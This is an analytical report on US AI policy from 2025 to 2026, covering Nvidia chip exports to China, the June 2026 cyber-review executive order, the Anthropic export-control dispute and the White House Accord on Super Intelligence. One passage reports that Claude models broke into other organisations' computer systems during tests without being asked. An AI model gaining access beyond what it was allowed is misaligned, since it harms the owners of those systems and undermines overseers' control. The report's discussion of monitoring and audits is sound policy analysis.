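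On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a 25% share of the sales. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The H200s had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect its share as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This route probably also had a legal purpose, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

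In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began judging H200 export applications case by case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that sales could not reduce the supply to American customers, buyers had to screen who used the chips, and an independent American laboratory had to test them.

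Deliveries were slow to follow. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that an official told Congress Nvidia had sold China no H200s by late February. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports testimony in which BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, still called exports "minimal". Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data centre chips in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A 25% charge on those sales would be about $600 million.

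On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments. Two days later Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published normally confidential licence records. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, including some for firms that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). EconoTimes points out that the records, dated 11 May, mark these chips "Approved, not shipped", so the number shows what the government was willing to allow, not what China received.

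### Do the sales keep China dependent?

In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended selling chips to China by saying he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese programmers who write for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and the money they spend with Nvidia does not fund Huawei's research. Technopolis News reports that Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

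Opponents reply that computing power is America's main advantage and that selling chips to China gives it away. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that H200s would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026)). The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued in a letter to Lutnick that controls on chipmaking machines and fast memory had kept Chinese factories from making advanced AI chips in large numbers. The letter cited a report that Beijing was rationing factory capacity because chips were scarce. If so, Chinese companies would use American chips in addition to every chip Huawei could make, so Huawei would lose few sales.

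Beijing has so far done more than Washington to limit H200 sales to China. It refused most deliveries, and Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that it would rather build up demand for Chinese chips. That weakens the argument that the sales will make China dependent on American chips. It also means that the sales have probably done less harm than Pottinger feared.

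Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad may be a larger gap in the export controls. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly outside China, according to Technopolis News. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any.

The administration acted against this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is about 760 H200s. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which restores part of the worldwide licensing the administration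 scrapped when it rescinded Biden's rule.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. One possible reason the bureau didn't write it is distrust of the bureau. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* had reported that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

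Congress may now take some of these decisions away from the president. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. The first would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The second would require companies to track chips after export, and the third would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. A year earlier, Nvidia successfully lobbied against a similar measure in the defence bill, with White House support. In early December 2026, the new measures were not yet law, and H200 chips could still be sold legally with a licence, though Nvidia had stopped making them.

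### Diplomacy without a safety agenda

Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned European governments against strict rules for American companies. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which China signed.

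Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that September that America "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Trump had sounded more open to cooperation the day before, when he told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to check compliance. He evidently objects more to international agreements that limit AI than to ones that use it.

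Trump has taken the same approach with China. In autumn 2026, around the time he announced the Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments by American companies, he turned down calls to work with China on AI safety. According to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), he did so despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

The United States and China can cooperate on AI without promising to slow its development, which would be hard to check, or doing joint technical work, which could help China catch up. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries could also warn each other about dangerous failures without sharing how their models work. Such warnings seem no riskier than selling China hundreds of thousands of chips.

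### How large is the lead?

By late 2026 the United States was ahead, though the size of its lead depends on the measure. Its lead in computing power is very large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Two sites don't represent two countries, but Epoch AI's explanation applies more widely. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work.

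The gap between models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Both comparisons leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the true gap is probably wider.

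America is losing on open-weight models. Raschka put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed leaders and three months behind Kimi. The Action Plan had called for American leadership in this area because people around the world can adopt such models for free. The gap should worry anyone who judges the race by market share.

Trump deserves limited credit for the US lead. Nvidia, the big cloud companies and the leading AI developers were ahead before he returned, and private investors have paid for most of the expansion. Controls on chipmaking equipment are the policy most clearly linked to China's chip shortage, and Trump deserves some credit for them because his first administration pressed the Netherlands not to let ASML sell China its most advanced machines. Biden then added broad controls on chips and equipment in October 2022. In his second term, Trump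 has kept the equipment controls but loosened those on chips, and the 2026 figures do not show the separate effect of each decision. Faster permits have had little time to make a difference, since a large data centre takes a year or more to build.

### Scientists and visas

Many researchers say that Trump is hurting America's chances in the AI race by undermining basic research. His 2026 budget proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic computer science research, by more than half, to $3.9 billion. The proposal largely spared AI programmes, and Congress rejected most of the cut. But the foundation cancelled well over a thousand existing grants in 2025. Protecting AI programmes has limited benefit, because AI also draws on mathematics, statistics and neuroscience, and because universities train the people whom AI companies hire.

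In September 2025 Trump also put a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which employers use to bring in skilled foreign workers. He said companies had abused the visas to replace Americans with cheaper staff, and some outsourcing firms had done so. But AI research in the United States depends heavily on immigrants. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had earned their undergraduate degrees in China than in the United States.

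The $100,000 H-1B fee probably does little to stop OpenAI or Google from hiring a star, since they pay such people far more. It also does not apply to most foreign students who switch to an H-1B while already in the country. The fee is a bigger obstacle for universities and start-ups that want to recruit from abroad, and Trump says his AI policy is meant to help start-ups. He has himself conceded that America lacks enough talent, answering "No, you don't" when Laura Ingraham of Fox News told him in November 2025 that the country had plenty of talented people.

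## What does Trump now say and do about the risks of advanced AI?

For most of 2025, Trump described AI as a contest that America had to win. "We have to grow that baby and let that baby thrive," he said in July, when he presented the Action Plan. He told the UN General Assembly in September that AI "can be dangerous", but fake video was still the danger that seemed most real to him. That month he dismissed a clip of a bag falling from a White House window as probably AI-made, then joked that if something really bad happened, he might blame AI.

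His policy changed in 2026, after an American company built a model that was unusually good at hacking.

### The order Trump would not sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Attackers can use such a flaw until someone writes a fix and users install it, so a model that finds flaws quickly helps whichever side, attackers or defenders, gets it first. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

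Officials drafted an order that would let the government examine such models before release. Bessent wanted Trump to sign it, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, also favoured some oversight. David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser but could still reach him by phone, was wary of the order, as was Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. They disagreed mostly about what a voluntary review would lead to. Sacks passed on a fear in the industry that it would become a licensing system in practice, slow American companies down and let China take the lead.

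Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hbefore it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning and "derailed it", according to an official quoted in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the order overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

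One unnamed source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", a mocking name for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Lennett attributes the phrase to Sacks. It describes Bessent poorly, because his first worry was the banks. It also leaves out part of Trump's own base. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the pro-Trump right had asked the president to go further and make testing compulsory.

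Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, thought the draft order was about as mild as a serious response could be. They accepted that a company that took part could release its model 90 days later than a rival that didn't, and that CAISI, the government's testing centre, might not have the staff to keep up. But they argued that dropping the order would not keep the government out of AI, because officials would still ask for access through back channels, on terms they made up each time.

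Trump signed an order nearly identical to the May draft on 2 June, without a ceremony. The main change was a shorter review window, cut from 90 days to 30, which made taking part much less burdensome. The order did little to address the fear that voluntary review would become an expectation, because the May draft had already ruled out compulsory licensing in the same words.

### How the June order works

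Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer systems. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their own networks. It also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about the flaws they found and decide which to fix first.

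The part about AI models gave officials 60 days to design a review, which runs as follows:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and sets a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides after consulting other officials. A model above the line is a "covered frontier model".
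3. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can repair critical systems before attackers have the same tool.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. Press accounts usually described the 30 days as time before public release.

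The benchmark measures only cyber skills. A model that was weak at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus would not qualify, though CAISI studies biological risks under separate voluntary agreements. The White House stressed the narrow scope on the day of signing, writing that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the review cannot be used as a licence. Agencies keep any powers they have under other laws.

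Reactions to the order split in unusual ways. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called it a "fundamental shift", while Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Adam Thierer, the free-market analyst who had backed repeal of the Biden order, thought the voluntary label was a fiction that would let officials extend their control over AI. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but worried that a vague threshold and a powerful NSA director would let the government "weaponize" the order against companies it disliked, such as Anthropic.

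### The quarrel with Anthropic

The administration's dispute with Anthropic had by then lasted eight months. In October 2025 Sacks had accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it scared politicians into passing rules that would hold back its smaller rivals. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the contract dispute went to court.

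On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos or Fable, the version of Mythos built for the public. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. The requirement covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had launched the models only days before and could not easily sort users by nationality, so it shut them down, as SiliconANGLE reported in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

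Lutnick withdrew the controls about two weeks later, citing his department's new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Londoño was right that Anthropic was exposed, though the threat came from export law rather than the NSA's new role. The episode also supports Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning about improvised terms. Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that the government did not publish the letter. Other developers therefore could not tell what would prompt one. That summer the White House also told OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model.

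### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the details of the voluntary review by 1 August, on schedule. A White House official confirmed two days later that they were finished but would not describe them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House invited leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, to see a draft at the office of the National Cyber Director (SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026)).

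On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published the framework, and there is no sign that it has done so since. More than 25 groups from the left and right wrote to ask for its release. According to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, they complained that the largest companies had seen the rules while most smaller and open-source developers had not.

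The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because attackers could learn from a published test of hacking skill which skills the government fears most. It is harder to see why the procedure should be secret too, since a start-up needs to know whom to contact, how long a review takes and how the government will protect its model.

There is also no public list of the models that the government has reviewed. Google disclosed one case when it announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, saying it was voluntarily giving the government early access. It released the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts (Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Commerce officials evidently examined Mythos and Fable too, but only after the launch and under the export controls.

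### What a developer owes the government

Since 2023, federal duties have changed twice for an American company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and finds in its own tests that the model is dangerously good at hacking.

| | Under the Biden order | January 2025 to June 2026 | Since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model into scope | More than 10^26 training operations, until Commerce chose other criteria | Nothing | Crossing a classified threshold for cyber skills |
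| Training plans and security | Company must report them | No duty | No duty |
| Results of safety tests | Company must report them | No duty, but it can let CAISI test the model | No duty, but it can give the government up to 30 days' access |
| Release after alarming results | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless officials use another power such as export controls |

The company has as few formal obligations now as it did in 2025, but refusing a review has become riskier because every large developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

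The June order does improve on Biden's in how it picks out models. Suppose the same company gets the same hacking skill from a quarter of the computation, 5 × 10^25 operations. The Biden order's interim threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed that model, while the NSA's test could still catch it. Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, already took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Biden's officials could have changed the threshold, but only after noticing the problem. California's law has the same weakness because it uses the same figure.

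On this evidence, the best system would combine the two orders, with a threshold based on what models can do and a duty to report. Trump has adopted the threshold but not the duty to report.

### From "hoax" to Accord

On 14 September 2026 Trump posted that fears of AI destroying humanity were a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. He was rejecting the idea that AI itself could get out of control. He has long taken seriously the harm that people can do with AI, from deepfakes to hacking, and the June order was about hacking, so the post did not strictly contradict it.

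But the timing was awkward, because since July Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Nobody had asked the models to attack real targets. Anthropic blamed the first cases on a misunderstanding, because its testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access when it was online. That makes the break-ins look less sinister, but they were still a failure of control.

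Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump sat down with the industry's leaders and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should have when they train and deploy frontier models:

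- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

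The Accord is broader than the June order, which covers only the cyber skills of models nearing release. The Accord also covers training, when several of the year's failures could have been discovered. But it gives the government no part in the checking, since the auditors report their findings to the company's own board.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, also signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start" (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*). The Accord is compatible with both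 views, since it allows that the measures may eventually belong in law.

Amodei's signature eased the quarrel, but the two sides still disagreed about the risks of AI. That week, Reuters described a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale that warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a fear Trump had just called a hoax.

### A new name for AI

On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and he asked Congress to put the new term into law. He had already objected to the old term in his July 2025 speech, saying "It's not artificial. It's genius." The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so companies' duties stay the same.

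Official documents are harder to understand now that "superintelligence" in a federal memo can mean ordinary software, such as a program that sorts mail. Researchers use the term for AI far more capable than people, which does not yet exist and is what so-called doomers worry about.

### Guardrails without regulation

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice-chairs include Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner who runs the government's personnel office, so Sacks's side of the argument is well represented. Clayton's background may matter as much, because in Trump's first term he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices company accounts. The Accord's layers of internal controls, auditors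 and board committees closely resemble those listed companies use for their finances.

In early November Trump sounded more open to safety rules. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These remarks are consistent if by guardrails he means promises that companies make and check for themselves. They also show how far his position had moved since September, when he was dismissing the largest risks.

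The task force set deadlines for those promises when it met the six companies on 3 December. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post.

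Kupor and others defend self-policing, and there is a reasonable case for it. Companies know their models better than any agency does, and tests that work on one generation of models may be useless on the next. Six competitors can also agree on a standard in months, while Congress has tried for more than a year without passing one. Lawmakers can then copy the companies' standard if it works.

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing a date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet its commitment by hiring one on 31 December, before anyone had examined a model. Like the AI companies, a listed company picks and pays its own financial auditor, but the law requires the audit,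 an official body inspects the auditors, and executives who lie about the results can go to prison. AI audits have none of these safeguards and few agreed standards.

### The cryptography findings

The 3 December meeting also dealt with mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, a danger that neither the June order nor the Accord was designed to address. OpenAI and Anthropic had each found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The White House repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

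The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They had told the government first, were withholding their methods, and had restricted internal access to the findings.

If the report is accurate, the NSA went well beyond the role Trump gave it in June, which was in a review that starts when a developer is preparing to share a model. Here the models had already produced the dangerous knowledge while still in the laboratory. The agency could only ask for the research to stop, because the June order gives it no power to require that.
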